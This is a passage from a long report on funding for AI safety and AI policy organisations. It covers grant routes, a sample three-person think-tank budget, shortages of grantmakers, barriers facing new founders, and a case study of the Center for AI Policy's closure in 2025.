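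| Halcyon Futures | Up to $3 million | Not published | Unclear for both |
| Project Tailwind, pre-seed | $200,000–$2 million | Not published | Policy ideas eligible if they target catastrophic AI risk; lobbying unclear |

### A budget for three people

The salaries and other costs below are invented but plausible for Washington. The group has a director, an analyst and a research assistant, and it pays a sponsor 7 per cent of its spending.

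| Item | Per year | 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Director | $150,000 | $225,000 |
| Analyst | $120,000 | $180,000 |
| Research assistant | $80,000 | $120,000 |
| Payroll taxes and benefits (24% of salaries) | $84,000 | $126,000 |
| Shared office | $24,000 | $36,000 |
| Travel and meetings | $18,000 | $27,000 |
| Software, insurance and outside experts | $24,000 | $36,000 |
| Subtotal | $500,000 | $750,000 |
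| Sponsor's fee (7%) | $35,000 | $52,500 |
| Total | $535,000 | $802,500 |

The group costs about $44,600 a month, or $178,000 per person a year, somewhat less than the $210,000 LawAI spends. Salaries would probably be lower in Brussels, but employers' social contributions and customary extras such as a thirteenth month's pay would offset part of the saving. Ashgro can host projects in most countries, so a Brussels team could also use an American sponsor.

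Founders should check what a sponsor's percentage applies to. If the fee is a share *f* of revenue and the group needs *C* for its own costs, it has to raise:

*C* / (1 − *f*)

If the fee is 10 per cent of revenue, the group would have to raise $833,333 to have $750,000 left to spend. The fee would then be $83,333, rather than the $75,000 a founder might expect.

At this budget, BlueDot's maximum grant of $200,000 would fund the team for four and a half months, and $150,000 from the Transformative AI Fund would fund it for less than three and a half, so these grants suit a founder working alone.

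Suppose a funder gives $535,000, which pays for the first year. The founder needs a month to write an application for second-year funding, up to five months for a decision if the funder is as slow as SFF was in 2026, and another month for the contract and payment. She therefore has to begin seven months before the money runs out, at the start of month 6. If the funder decides in three months, she can wait until the start of month 8. If she spends a third of her time on the search for seven months, that time costs about $36,000 in pay and benefits, slightly more than the sponsor charges for the whole year.

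If the new funder warned her at the start of month 10 that the money would be three months late, her remaining $133,750 would have to last six months instead of three, which allows about $22,300 a month. Her pay and benefits, the office, other running costs and the sponsor's fee come to $22,470 a month, so she would have to let both employees go almost immediately to survive the delay. If she learned of the delay only in month 12, the group would have no money for three months.

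A first grant of $802,500 for the full 18 months would be much safer. It falls well within Tailwind's pre-seed range, and the founder could start looking for more money in month 12, with 11 months of work to show instead of five.

### The first renewal

A think tank that applies for funding in month 6 may have published only one report. The funder can't expect a new law by then, but it can check whether the founder did what she promised, whether the people she hired are good and whether officials are using the work. An email from an agency asking for a second exercise is better evidence than a long list of meetings. A funder is also more likely to believe a founder who describes an idea that failed and what she changed afterwards.

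Renewing a grant can be harder than winning the first one. A new think tank competes at first with other promising plans, but a year later its funder may compare its results with those of an institute that has advised the same agency for five years. The Center for AI Policy got through its first stages and then ran out of money. A founder can reduce the risk of running out by approaching a second funder before she needs one, since a funder that has followed the work for several months can decide faster.

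### Two real beginnings

CSET, a research institute at Georgetown University, skipped most of this sequence. Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million over five years, or about $11 million a year. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Helen Toner, another early leader, had worked at Open Philanthropy.

Matheny didn't need a small grant to show that officials would listen to him, because he had recently been an official himself. The university supplied a legal home, a payroll and a name that policymakers in Washington already trusted. Five years of funding let CSET hire translators and collect data before it had results to show. The centre continued after Matheny left for the White House in 2021, so it did not depend only on his connections.

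Encode started with students and almost no money. Sneha Revanur was 15 when she founded it in 2020 to oppose Proposition 25, a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with assessments of the risk of releasing each defendant. She and other volunteers objected to the algorithms behind such assessments. Voters rejected the measure that November, but the bail industry had funded a much bigger campaign against it, so the result is poor evidence of what the students achieved.

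The campaign showed that Revanur could recruit people and keep them working without pay, which a funder can't learn from a proposal. Encode could also survive without a grant renewal, since it had few salaries to pay. But starting with volunteers was slow. Encode took about five years to go from that first campaign to sponsoring California's AI safety law, and by then it had paid staff and large grants. Volunteers can fill a hearing room, but a legislature may want amended text by the next morning, and students may not be able to write it in time because they have classes.

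## What keeps new organisations from being funded

Funders say they can't find enough good organisations to support, while founders say they can't get money. Both can be right, because funders may want projects that nobody proposes and may lack the time to properly assess the proposals they receive.

In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025), Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on AI governance and policy, wrote that perhaps most of the activities that would help had no significant project working on them. His examples included policy advice in neglected countries, a better system for reporting AI incidents, and technology for verifying international treaties. He attributed this to a lack of promising applications.

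In May 2026 he described a second shortage, of grantmakers. He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety over the next several years, but very few people could investigate grants for them. If Coefficient Giving hired one fewer grantmaker, he wrote, millions of dollars would usually go unspent for another year.

### Muehlhauser and Alexander

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubted this. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well by Coefficient Giving's own standards: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. Between them, they study AI models, train researchers and support journalists. He called the list a quick proof of concept, but if he was even roughly right, Coefficient Giving could have granted another $50 million without hiring anyone.

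Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), where he has sometimes been an evaluator. SFF hires evaluators for a month or two, and they direct millions of dollars largely by common sense. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and that if it does more harm than good, SFF should stop.

Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient Giving rates highly might still be short of money:

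- The group wants other funders, so that it depends less on Coefficient Giving, and their money is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to clear Coefficient Giving's bar.
- It found a use for more money soon after its last grant, and staff can't keep reopening every case.
- It is waiting for a renewal or expansion that nobody has had time to investigate.

Only the reason about the bar is an argument against giving a group more money from Coefficient Giving. The two reasons about staff time largely support Alexander's complaint, because Coefficient Giving has the money but hasn't made a decision. The wish for other funders means that even a quick yes from Coefficient Giving might not solve a group's problem. Muehlhauser declined to discuss the five groups individually, so outsiders can't tell which reason applies to which group. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient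 Giving had already funded almost all of the five, most within the previous year.

Muehlhauser replied that SFF's evaluators respond to applications, whereas his new staff would spend much of their time identifying missing organisations and recruiting founders. He also had information that made him doubt some of SFF's recent choices. These are reasonable grounds for hiring specialists, but they don't explain why part-time evaluators couldn't handle some of the simpler renewals.

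All five of Alexander's examples were organisations that funders already knew. An unknown applicant takes more of a grantmaker's time, because the grantmaker has to find out who she is.

### The price of a grantmaker's hour

Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He had just spent two and a half years on Muehlhauser's team, which regularly rejected or delayed proposals that might have met its funding standard, mostly because it had too few people to evaluate them.

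Muehlhauser told job applicants that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. For someone who works 2,000 hours a year, the lower figure means:

$30 million / 2,000 hours = $15,000 an hour

If a grantmaker spends ten hours investigating a $50,000 grant, she gives away only $5,000 per hour of work. If she directs about $30 million in total, that grant would have to do three times as much good per dollar as her other grants to justify the time. If she directs $100 million, it would have to do ten times as much. So when budgets grow faster than staff, a small applicant can become less attractive to a large funder even though there is more money to give away.

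Budgets have grown faster than the number of grantmakers. Hazell's range for that number implies that each grantmaker directed between $9 million and $19 million of the $566 million on Manifund's list for 2025. The same number of people would have to direct $31 million to $62 million each in 2026. The real increase is probably smaller because funders have hired since Hazell made his estimate, and the estimate itself is uncertain: he spent 20 minutes on it and had low confidence in it. Manifund now counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI teams alone, although not all of them investigate grants.

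Some experienced grantmakers doubt that more staff would solve the problem. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh argues that the field is weakest at noticing important ideas that others underrate. He says full-time grantmakers find it hard to form convictions about unfashionable work because they spend little time building organisations or doing research. If he is right, a larger staff would mostly approve more of the same kinds of project.

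Some evidence also suggests that good projects are scarce. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back its funding. But when his team tried to find out what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised at how few excellent projects were ready to start. This search covered only technical research and would have missed any idea that still needed a founder.

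An ordinary application makes that last problem worse because, as *What's wrong with grantmaking* observes, it requires one person to identify a gap in the field, design a project to fill it and be the right person to run it. A former diplomat might run a treaty-verification project very well but never think of proposing one, while a researcher who sees the need may not want to manage staff.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, runs the Launch Sequence, which separates proposing a project from leading it. The institute pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes and $1,000 for ideas it uses, then helps to find funding and someone to lead the work. But people may be less willing to leave a career for someone else's plan than for their own.

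### Many applicants for few grants

The platform grantmaking.ai ran an unusually open funding round in 2026, with $1 million from a single donor, Anton Makiievskyi. Applicants could receive $5,000 to $50,000 and did not need a legal entity, according to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*.

| Stage | Applications | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 581 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 438 | 75% |
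| Endorsed by a reviewer | 91 | 16% |
| Funded | 33 | 6% |

The average grant was $30,303. If all 33 recipients were among the 91 endorsed projects, another 58 had a reviewer's support but received no grant. Funding them at the same average would have cost about $1.8 million, less than Coefficient Giving expects to commit on an average day in 2026. One reviewer's endorsement is a weaker test than a full investigation, so some of the 58 may not have merited funding. But at this level, a shortage of money clearly stopped projects that a knowledgeable reviewer wanted to fund.

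A 6 per cent acceptance rate is low but not unusual for an open call. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 42 grants from 654 applications to a general programme, also 6 per cent. The programme rejected some good ideas because its evaluators couldn't study them deeply enough to feel comfortable. SFF made 115 grants from about 200 applications in its main 2026 round, but nearly all the applicants had already persuaded a speculator. Acceptance rates therefore depend heavily on who can apply, and a short form will attract many people with weak plans.

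More money should ease this barrier unless the number of applicants grows as fast. It hasn't yet helped grantmaking.ai, whose organisers hoped to give about $1 million a month if the first round went well but had not announced a second round by November.

### Funders without an open door

Much of the money isn't open to applications from founders. The table groups the funders on Manifund's list by how a stranger could approach them in November 2026.

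| Route | Funders | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General applications | SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot Impact, GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund, Transformative AI Fund | $142 million (8%) |
| Specific calls only | Coefficient Giving | $1,000 million (54%) |
| Neither | OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis, AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences | $710 million (38%) |

The last group isn't completely closed to applicants. Macroscopic reads emails, though it doesn't answer most proposals, and it offered the joint call with Astralis described earlier. The OpenAI Foundation has never published a way to apply for AI safety money.

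The funders that take general applications gave about $42 million in 2025, or 7 per cent of that year's total. The money available to applicants they don't already know has more than tripled, but its share of the total has hardly changed.

Policy groups in particular lost a large route to funding when Coefficient Giving closed its open call for AI governance on 25 January 2026. Applicants first sent a short statement that should take no more than an hour to write. Most could expect an answer within a week, and successful ones then wrote a full proposal. A strong application could also reach more than 20 other philanthropists. Coefficient Giving had intended to keep the call open indefinitely, but *Request for Proposals* explains that the funder wanted more staff time for finding and filling gaps itself. It expects to open other governance calls but hasn't said when.

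Coefficient Giving's decision makes sense if its staff can identify gaps better than applicants can. But it also makes the staff less likely to hear about policy ideas they haven't thought of themselves. Project Tailwind, which opened in September, gave founders another way to seek funding, but its smallest grants are $200,000.

### Knowing the right people

A funder that recruits its own founders can recruit only people it has heard of. *What's wrong with grantmaking* makes this point about active grantmaking, which depends on busy staff happening to know someone suitable. Project Tailwind's scouts and paid referrals extend its network by a step or two, but a county emergency manager in Ohio who knows nobody in AI safety would still probably have to find Tailwind on her own.

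Funders rely on acquaintances partly because they can check them quickly. Hazell met some dishonest applicants, though fewer than he had expected. A call to a trusted colleague can settle a question that would otherwise take days. The grantmakers may also have similar backgrounds. Muehlhauser said that generalist jobs on his team can suit people straight out of university and gave four examples. A reader replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

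Growth will probably worsen this barrier for a while, because new donors will want trusted advice quickly. The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund also removed a well-known place to apply at any time without an introduction. Parikh hopes its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, will fill that role.

### Proof that only money can buy

Coefficient Giving judged applicants to its governance call partly on whether they had managed similar projects well. It applied a higher standard to general support, which typically went to organisations with a record of success, and it discouraged new organisations with broad aims. A founder could propose one well-defined project, and named advisers could partly make up for a short record. But a think tank that wants to respond to whatever Congress does next needs flexible funding, which is the hardest kind to get.

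Even grantmaking.ai, which welcomed individuals, wanted applicants to justify exploratory work with their past work. Some programmes have rules that exclude new groups. OpenAI's $50 million fund for nonprofits working on subjects such as AI literacy and civic life accepted only those with annual budgets of $500,000 to $10 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

Paperwork can create the same circular problem. *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some* (2026) describes a first-time applicant to SFF who needed a company with a bank account to apply as a business, but was forming the company only for the application. A bank refused to open the account, probably because the company was a few days old.

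Funders know that a good organisation can begin with few results to show. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students in Stanford's existential risk group were running as a side project. The programme had five fellows in its first cohort and later became MATS, which now trains about 100 researchers at a time and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. One success doesn't show how often such grants succeed, and Hazell says that many of the best examples are too sensitive to publish.

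The new early-stage grants ease this barrier for people who need a few months to test an idea, but they do less for a group that has spent its first grant and now wants general support.

### Waiting for an answer

Arkose, a nonprofit that helped experienced machine learning professionals move into safety research, spent the year before it closed applying to every major funder in the field and several smaller ones. It had called 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025, and 78 per cent of them said the first call had sped up their involvement. *Arkose is closing* says that the organisation ran out of funding and received little or no feedback from funders. The funders may have had good reasons to decline, since a survey of people who accepted a call is modest evidence of impact, but without more feedback Arkose couldn't tell what to change.

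Funding delays also affect people who haven't yet started an organisation. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that the number of founders depends on how much people must give up to try. Someone who can't get an answer in time may take a PhD place or a secure job instead. The funder may then conclude that founders are scarce, even though its own delay contributed to the shortage.

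Having more money doesn't by itself make a funder decide faster. Coefficient Giving has become faster by cutting steps from its investigations, and BlueDot Impact by keeping its forms short and its grants small. Schmidt Sciences closed two calls for technical safety research in May 2026 and planned to decide over the summer, but by November it had announced no winners.

### Money from someone else

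Because one funder provides more than half of the money, a group that wants independence from it, or that it has rejected, has to compete for the rest. Growth in funding should help most with this problem. The other funders on Manifund's list expect to give $852 million in 2026, up from $157 million in 2025, though much of the 2026 figure is still based on plans and guesses.

Funders can also wait for one another. In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, Zach advises against always trying to be the donor of last resort, who pays only when nobody else will. If three funders each wait for the others, a project they all like may get nothing. He says that agreeing on a fair way to split the cost is messy, but that it is often clear which funder should pay.

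Small donors have fewer places to send their money now that the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's public fund have closed. Giving What We Can, which recommends charities to donors, says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it can't use its evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund to judge a successor with a new team and a different scope.

### Founders outside the United States

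The governance call was open to applicants from any country, but organisations that US law didn't recognise as charities had to go through extra checks, and local rules on foreign money could delay them further. Coefficient Giving gives founders outside the United States a similar warning about Project Tailwind. These delays affect some of the people Muehlhauser most wants to find, since policy work in neglected countries came first on his list of gaps. A group in Nairobi or Jakarta may also have no local donor to pay its staff while it waits.

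Larger budgets can pay for lawyers but don't change the legal checks. New funders help more, because the GTR AI Safety Fund accepts applicants from anywhere and Lightcone Commons can pay organisations outside the United States. Europe's older foundations can't meet the demand there. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) reports a record 325 proposals in a year when the fund distributed €2.4 million, or about €7,400 per proposal received.

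### Competing with AI companies for staff

Many of the people best able to explain AI to a legislature could earn far more at the companies that build it. Nonprofit salaries are rising in response. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs SFF's grant process, advertised engineering jobs at $250,000 to $350,000 in November 2026. The director in the example budget for a three-person think tank earned $150,000.

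Coefficient Giving has encouraged its existing grantees to budget for higher salaries to compete for top talent. This makes hiring harder for a new group with a $150,000 grant. Funders also recruit from the same small pool of candidates. Hazell urges people choosing between a think tank and a grantmaking job to take grantmaking more seriously, although he concedes that founding ambitious organisations may be even more neglected.

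So far, growth has probably made this barrier worse. It may ease after spring 2027, when many Anthropic employees will be able to sell most of their shares. Some of them could then afford to start a nonprofit without worrying much about their salary.

### The case for saying no

Funders have serious reasons to reject most proposals. A weak policy group can waste its grant and also harm other groups, because officials it misleads may distrust the next group that asks for a meeting. The first grant also makes later grants easier to get, so a bad funding decision can keep a weak group going for years.

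Zach also warns that a funder choosing among proposals with uncertain prospects tends to pick those it has overestimated, a problem known as the winner's curse. Projects that other funders have already declined need particular care.

He argues too that funders gain little from agonising over borderline cases. Suppose a project does *k* times as much good per dollar as the weakest grant a funder would make. Moving an amount *M* to it from such a grant gains:

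*M* × (*k* − 1)

The gain on $1 million is $9 million if *k* is 10, but only $500,000 if *k* is 1.5. An hour spent finding or creating an outstanding project is therefore worth much more than an hour spent on a borderline one, which supports Coefficient Giving's decision to close its governance call.

This calculation assumes that the $1 million would otherwise go to another project straight away. If it would instead sit in an account for a year, as Muehlhauser says often happens, the grant should be compared with what the money could do later. Coefficient Giving expects money to be worth more to organisations now than in two years. While money is unspent for lack of staff, a funder has reason to lower its standard for proposals that are quick to check and unlikely to do harm.

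Zach follows a rule of this kind for small projects. He would fund every one that is in scope and looks great, provided it is hard to imagine the grant turning out much worse than wasting the money. He also thinks a larger share of small projects in his own area carry serious risks.

*AI safety undervalues founders* argues more broadly for letting more people into the field, on the grounds that the field can keep high standards for research grants and more advanced training, and that growth would be worthwhile even if average quality fell. This argument suits research, where a bad first paper does little harm, but a lobbyist can do lasting damage in her first month. A funder might therefore pay a new policy group to research and draft for six months before paying for meetings with legislators.

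Almost nobody has published evidence on how high funders should set the bar. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* follows up the projects its programme funded, but it relies on grantees' own reports, and many grantees hadn't replied. Manifund's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (2025) discusses disappointing grants as well as good ones. In Manifold Markets' *Austin's Scores*, a judge of forecasting projects found that a few accounted for most of the value, and thought his own valuations could easily be wrong by a factor of two. These reviews cover only funded projects, so they can't show what funders lost by rejecting others.

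A better test would be to follow the applicants just above and just below the bar for two or three years. If those below it found money elsewhere and did about as well, the bar was too high. A funder could also choose by lottery among borderline proposals that seem safe, so that the two groups differed only by chance. To check for harm, it could ask congressional staff which groups had misled them or made them less willing to discuss AI.

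A good first step would be to compare the 58 projects that grantmaking.ai endorsed but apparently didn't fund with the 33 that were funded immediately, which anyone could do in 2028. Some of the 58 may still get money, because Lightcone Commons imports applications from that round.

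## Research against advocacy: the closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied Congress for strict AI safety laws for about two years and closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. Groups that funders reject usually close with little public record, but two of CAIP's staff published long accounts of what it did and how funders responded. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, mainly blames funders who prefer research to lobbying. In *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* (2025), Tristan Williams, a CAIP researcher, gives more weight to the group's own mistakes.

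### From four volunteers to ten staff

Four volunteers with no political experience launched CAIP in June 2023 as a 501(c)(4), which allowed it to lobby without limit. It hired its first professionals that winter, and much of the original team left soon afterwards. One of the new employees was Green-Lowe, a former product-safety lawyer hired to write model legislation. He ended up running the organisation and, until October 2024, also wrote all its funding applications.

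CAIP wanted a law requiring developers of the most advanced AI systems to hire independent safety auditors. A small government office would check the audits and could block a system's release if not satisfied. The government would also get emergency powers to act against an AI system that was escaping human control. CAIP did not ask for a ban on superintelligence. Green-Lowe wrote that mentioning one to congressional staff led to "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", whereas talk of audits brought invitations to return.

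CAIP raised money easily in 2024. Several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour call. Green-Lowe needed about 80 hours to recruit an employee but only about one hour to raise the money for that person's annual salary. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $288,000 for CAIP that year. By January 2025 CAIP had ten staff and needed at least $1.6 million a year.

CAIP's funding then fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and JueYan Zhang, who runs AISTOF, declined to help. In May 2025 Green-Lowe publicly appealed for donations. CAIP had about $150,000 left, enough to pay its staff until the end of the month. He still hoped for money from five sources, but the Future of Life Institute would not announce its grants until June, and SFF would probably not pay before September. Another donor had promised money to a partner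 charity that CAIP was setting up, but was waiting for the IRS. By the summer CAIP had stopped operating.

### What two years of lobbying produced

CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional staff, ran 20 events and appeared in 46 news stories. Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP met most of the staff responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. Even if all 406 meetings took place in one year, they would allow quarterly meetings with only about 100 people, fewer than one for every five members of Congress.

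Meeting counts are weak evidence of influence, because offices often meet with groups they have no intention of helping. Green-Lowe accepts this but argues that CAIP got further, because senior staff met with it repeatedly and asked for its advice.

The edits to draft bills are better evidence. Three offices accepted changes that CAIP suggested, such as giving a safety office more powers or protecting its officials' financial independence. None of the three bills passed, which Green-Lowe attributes to an unusually unproductive Congress. He would not name the offices because that would break Washington's norms, so outsiders can't compare the drafts or ask whether the offices would have made the changes anyway.

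CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills. It was the only listed supporter of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a 2024 bill that would have provided $5 million to develop ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers. Two years later, the chief executives of three leading AI companies signed the open letter calling for mandatory DNA screening. There is no evidence that CAIP's endorsement led to their support.

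Williams concludes that nobody really knows how much CAIP achieved, and CAIP's strategy made this hard to find out. Green-Lowe thinks Congress was ready to act on AI in spring 2023, but the AI safety movement had no concrete bill to offer and no lobbyists to promote one. CAIP wanted to have a bill and lobbyists ready for the next such moment, which might come only after a disaster. Judging that plan by the laws Congress passed in two quiet years would be unfair, but a funder deciding whether to renew CAIP's funding would have had little else to check.

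### The case that funders favour research

In *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a series of seven posts, Green-Lowe argues more broadly that AI companies have strong financial reasons to take risks and that only political pressure will change this. He says researchers have already explained the problem and proposed remedies, but many of these remedies are "orphaned", meaning nobody has turned them into bills or asked a legislator to introduce them. He gives eleven examples.

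Green-Lowe used job titles on public websites and LinkedIn to count the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in US AI governance, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He left out CAIP's ten employees because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates lowers the ratio to 3.1. Researchers also brief officials, but Green-Lowe calculates that the ratio would still be almost three to one if they all spent a tenth of their time on this and were half as effective as full-time advocates.

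Williams shares the list behind these figures only on request, so most readers can't check how he classified borderline cases. He accepts that research and advocacy are hard to separate at places such as RAND and CSET, where researchers work with policymakers, but he still thinks a ratio of five to one is more realistic.

Green-Lowe explains why the ratio matters by comparing researchers to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor can make 1,000 carpenters more efficient, but if there are only two people on the site, both should be building. The comparison assumes that research is useful only through the movement's own advocates. But LawAI's staff took their analysis of the moratorium on state AI laws to Congress themselves, and an official can use a good study without meeting a lobbyist.

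Green-Lowe also examined the careers of staff at five AI safety funders and found only one person who definitely had expertise in political advocacy. When he included people with less experience as fractions of an expert, he counted the equivalent of 19 researchers and five advocates. He suspects that former researchers find research proposals easier to appreciate. One SFF evaluator told CAIP that they weren't a Washington insider and had mainly relied on people who were. But SFF had funded CAIP the year before, so a lack of political experience doesn't always stop a funder from supporting lobbyists.

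### How much money goes to advocacy

Williams writes that less than 3 per cent of AI safety funding pays for direct advocacy, by which he means the kind of lobbying that 501(c)(4) groups do. He found a share below 2 per cent in published grants, but funders don't publish every grant and may be especially likely to leave out political ones. He is 90 per cent confident that the true share is between 1 and 15 per cent. His central figure of 2.5 per cent comes from an unnamed person who knows the field. He is also unsure how much funders spend on AI safety each year, so his range for the amount spent on advocacy is very wide.

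| | Total AI safety spending | Share for direct advocacy | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $400 million | 1% | $4 million |
| Best guess | $800 million | 2.5% | $20 million |
| Highest | $2 billion | 15% | $300 million |

The arithmetic for the best guess is right, but the highest amount in Williams's range is 75 times the lowest. "Less than 3 per cent" is therefore an informed guess, and the share could be five times as large within that range.

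His total is also higher than Manifund's $566 million for 2025. About $14 million is 2.5 per cent of Manifund's figure, and would be 5 to 9 per cent of the $160 million to $305 million that probably went to policy work. The share of policy money is a better guide to how funders choose between policy research and lobbying.

Even 9 per cent seems low for a field seeking new laws, though there is no agreed figure for the right share, and a few experienced lobbyists cost much less than a large research institute.

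### CAIP's own mistakes

When he started writing, Williams believed that funders broadly opposed advocacy. He partly changed his mind after several people who knew the funders told him that CAIP was mainly responsible for its own problems. As a former employee who wants more money for advocacy, he had little reason to exaggerate the organisation's faults.

The most common criticism was that CAIP hired too quickly. Some employees were poorly suited to their jobs, and the team lacked important skills, including technical expertise. A reorganisation solved only part of the problem. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two members of the founding team left early. One team member who left had come to doubt that Congress would pass significant legislation within a few years, was not excited about the team, and did not find advocacy a good fit.

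Co-founder Thomas Larsen left in spring 2024, less than a year after CAIP launched. Green-Lowe accepts that his departure counted against the group but thinks funders gave it far too much weight. It would still have worried any careful funder, because a new group's founders are often the best evidence a funder has about it.

Open Philanthropy gave its reasons in a rejection letter that Green-Lowe later published. It praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted the group's "political aptitudes" and found its lobbying record too weak. It also said it had an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) advocacy groups, partly because their tax treatment makes donations scarce.

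The letter supports both explanations. Open Philanthropy thought CAIP was better at policy than at lobbying, and it also held lobbying groups to an unusually high standard. It was still willing to fund them, and made large grants to both the charitable and the lobbying arms of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). A research institute with CAIP's staffing problems might have survived, but this can't be tested.

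Green-Lowe complained that the letter contained no scores or benchmarks, so he couldn't tell what record would have been good enough. He had spent five years helping counties award grants for homelessness services under a published points system, and he wants AI funders to adopt a similar one. One grantmaker objected that advocacy groups would chase the points, for instance by arranging hundreds of meetings with junior staff. Green-Lowe would add points for the quality of the meetings. Somebody would still have to judge that quality, and he and Open Philanthropy disagreed about quality in the first place. But CAIP might have learned of the problem from published criteria before it hired ten people.

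CAIP also had very small reserves for its size. Green-Lowe argues that it could not shrink, because its two lobbyists covered 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees, and needed policy experts, organisers and a communications director to support them. When CAIP tried to manage without some of these people, congressional offices asked whom it represented and it had no good answer. But ControlAI's only employee in Canada briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, so lobbying can start on a smaller scale, at least in a less crowded capital and with a larger organisation's help.

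### Whether advocacy is too risky to fund

Funders worry that a bad lobbying group could take legislators' time from better groups, turn AI safety into a partisan cause, or help pass a harmful law.

Williams doubts that groups with the same goal compete much for legislators' time. A member of Congress who came to CAIP's demonstration of AI risks later attended other AI safety events, and Williams thinks the demonstration probably increased his interest. This is weak evidence, because a politician who accepts such an invitation may already have been interested.

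Another of CAIP's own estimates makes the worry look more serious. Green-Lowe thinks a typical congressional staffer has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. One half-hour meeting with CAIP could use up all that time, and the staffer might then refuse to see a better group. The problem is smaller with staff who specialise in AI and can spend hours on it each week.

Many of the staffers CAIP met had never heard that AI could cause a catastrophe. An able lobbyist could do a lot of good in such a first meeting, but a clumsy one could put an office off the subject for years. Williams cites Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, who has pointed out that first impressions matter and that ideas are hard to retract.

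CAIP tried to stay nonpartisan. It hired lobbyists who had worked for Republicans and Democrats. In April 2025 it rewrote its model law to rely more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy, which it hoped would appeal to Republicans.

Williams adds that AI was becoming a political issue anyway. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, which quotes extracts from *Politico*, describes a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta that also involved Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. Representative Ted Lieu had once called for regulation because advanced AI alarmed him, but by the time of the campaign he wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. That was a fair question, and without safety advocates he would have heard the answer mainly from industry. Lieu later proposed the kill-switch bill of 2026.

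Two rival networks spent tens of millions of dollars in an election, so funders can hardly keep AI out of politics by refusing to pay for lobbyists. They can still refuse to support people who are likely to tie AI safety to one party.

The worry about bad laws comes from how long federal laws last. According to Williams, Congress fully repeals less than one law per two-year term on average. Williams suggests that a law could expire automatically unless Congress renewed it, but this would also make a good law easier to lose. Green-Lowe sees the durability of laws as a reason to lobby Congress, since a new president can cancel an executive order, as happened to President Biden's 2023 order on AI. For CAIP, the danger of a lasting bad law was small because its model law had little chance of passing soon. Funders have more reason to worry about a group whose bill is close to a vote.

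These risks justify choosing lobbyists more carefully than researchers, but they don't explain all of the shortage. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged in its letter that several advocacy groups were doing great work and that there were not enough donors to fund them all.

### The suspicion about donors' shares

Some readers of the two accounts suspected another motive. One reader, replying to Green-Lowe's appeal, pointed out that most of the big funders have investments in AI companies or close ties to people who do, and suggested that a group may find it harder to raise money the better it is at slowing AI down. The reader was not confident of this and gave Jaan Tallinn as a counterexample, since he was an early investor in Anthropic but had supported CAIP.

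Williams doubted that funders were protecting their profits. He thought it more likely that some trust AI companies to behave responsibly and so think it is too early to lobby for tough rules. Another reader replied that a stake in a company can influence people who are not greedy, because the company's success also brings them pride and money for their charitable goals.

The grants don't settle the matter. Open Philanthropy's support for ARI shows that it would pay for lobbying, but Green-Lowe describes ARI as more focused than CAIP on moderate bills, such as funding for voluntary standards. In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, who has invested in Anthropic, supplied $480,000 of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant to PauseAI Global. A donor who wanted to protect his shares would be unlikely to support a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. However, the fund's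 evaluators recommended the grant, so it is weaker evidence of his views than a gift he had chosen himself.

### What has changed since

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has been the most open of the large funders about supporting lobbyists and campaigners. The table shows the amounts it lists for five groups, including $1 million that Tallinn gave the CAIS Action Fund in 2024 outside the main round.

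| Group | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP | $288,000 | None | None |
| CAIS Action Fund | $2,621,000 | $772,000 | None |
| Encode | $50,000 | $516,000 | None |
| Secure AI Project | None | $383,000 | None |
| PauseAI (global and German groups) | None | None | $1,535,000 |
| Total | $2,959,000 | $1,671,000 | $1,535,000 |

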